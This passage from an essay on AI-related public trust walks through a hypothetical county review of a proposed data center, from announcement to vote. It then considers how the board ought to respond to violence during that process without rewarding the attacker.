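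If Coxon is right, asking executives to sound even calmer would mean asking them to mislead people about a danger to their lives. The public would probably find out and then have less reason to believe the next reassurance, just as the false account of Michalon's death gave French protesters good reason to doubt the authorities. Companies can be candid about the risk and still drop the claim that nothing can stop it. Saying "This could kill people, and here is who has the power to halt it" would frighten people, but it would also give them something lawful to do. The message would be more convincing from a company that supported giving someone that power.

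### A disputed data center, from announcement to vote

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center in a county with 16,000 households. The developer would pay $8 million a year in local tax, or $500 per household.

In January the developer asks the county to sign a confidentiality agreement. County rules let officials keep the land price secret, but within two weeks they must publish the company's name and the project's expected power and water use. In February every household within two miles gets a letter naming a planner who will answer questions. The letter explains that the county board can decide on the site, noise, water and traffic, and it gives the date of the state commission's hearing on electricity rates, which the board cannot set.

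The developer then pays for a study by engineers the county chooses. The engineers find that the backup generators would be too loud at 60 homes and that the cooling system would overdraw the wells in a dry summer. In June, 24 residents chosen by lot recommend a cooling system that reuses its water, a wider buffer around the site and a fund for damaged wells. Nine of the 24 oppose the project altogether and publish their own statement.

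The board answers every recommendation in writing, holds its hearing in August and approves the project in September by five votes to four. It accepts the cooling system and the fund but requires a narrower buffer than the panel wanted. Construction cannot start for 60 days, so opponents have time to go to court.

A woman who wanted no data center has still lost. She may think the five members were wrong, and she can campaign against them at the next election. But it would be hard for her to say truthfully that nobody had listened, because she learned about the project eight months before the vote instead of three weeks, the study confirmed her worry about the wells, and the board changed the plan because of it.

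The process takes most of a year, and the developer may prefer a county with a less demanding one, which is a reason for states to set the same minimum rules everywhere. It also does nothing for a resident who believes that AI will end humanity. In February, the board would have to tell him that it has no power over that risk, and this answer will satisfy him only if some national body has that power.

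### If someone attacks during the process

Suppose that in July someone shoots at a board member's house and leaves a note demanding that the county reject the project. If the board then votes no, other people may conclude that shooting works. The concern has some basis. ETA's murders probably did keep the Lemóniz plant from opening, and activists elsewhere copied the illegal but peaceful method that had succeeded at Wyhl.

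But refusing every concession after an attack would also let the gunman decide the outcome. Four board members may have opposed the project since spring because of the wells, and thousands of lawful opponents would lose because of what a stranger did. The board can limit both problems by keeping to the timetable it published in February and judging the project on the evidence, with written reasons. It should not speed up the vote, cancel the hearing or add a concession that nobody had proposed before July. If it needs more security, it can move the hearing to a safer building and still let people speak.

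Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by making reforms before violence occurs. If a legislature grants a right of appeal a week after a bombing, it may appear to be rewarding the attack, even if the reform was overdue.

Better remedies would not satisfy anti-technology extremists, who reject reform altogether and would probably see a well-run hearing as a more polite form of control. Someone in acute psychosis may not be weighing legal options. For these people, prevention depends on medical care, police work and protecting likely targets. Lubrano still recommends engaging with lawful critics, because extremists draw on wider fears that a government can address. A cell that burns power cables needs only a few people to join it, shelter it or keep quiet, but some of them might refuse if their local council had recently changed a plan after hearing their objections.
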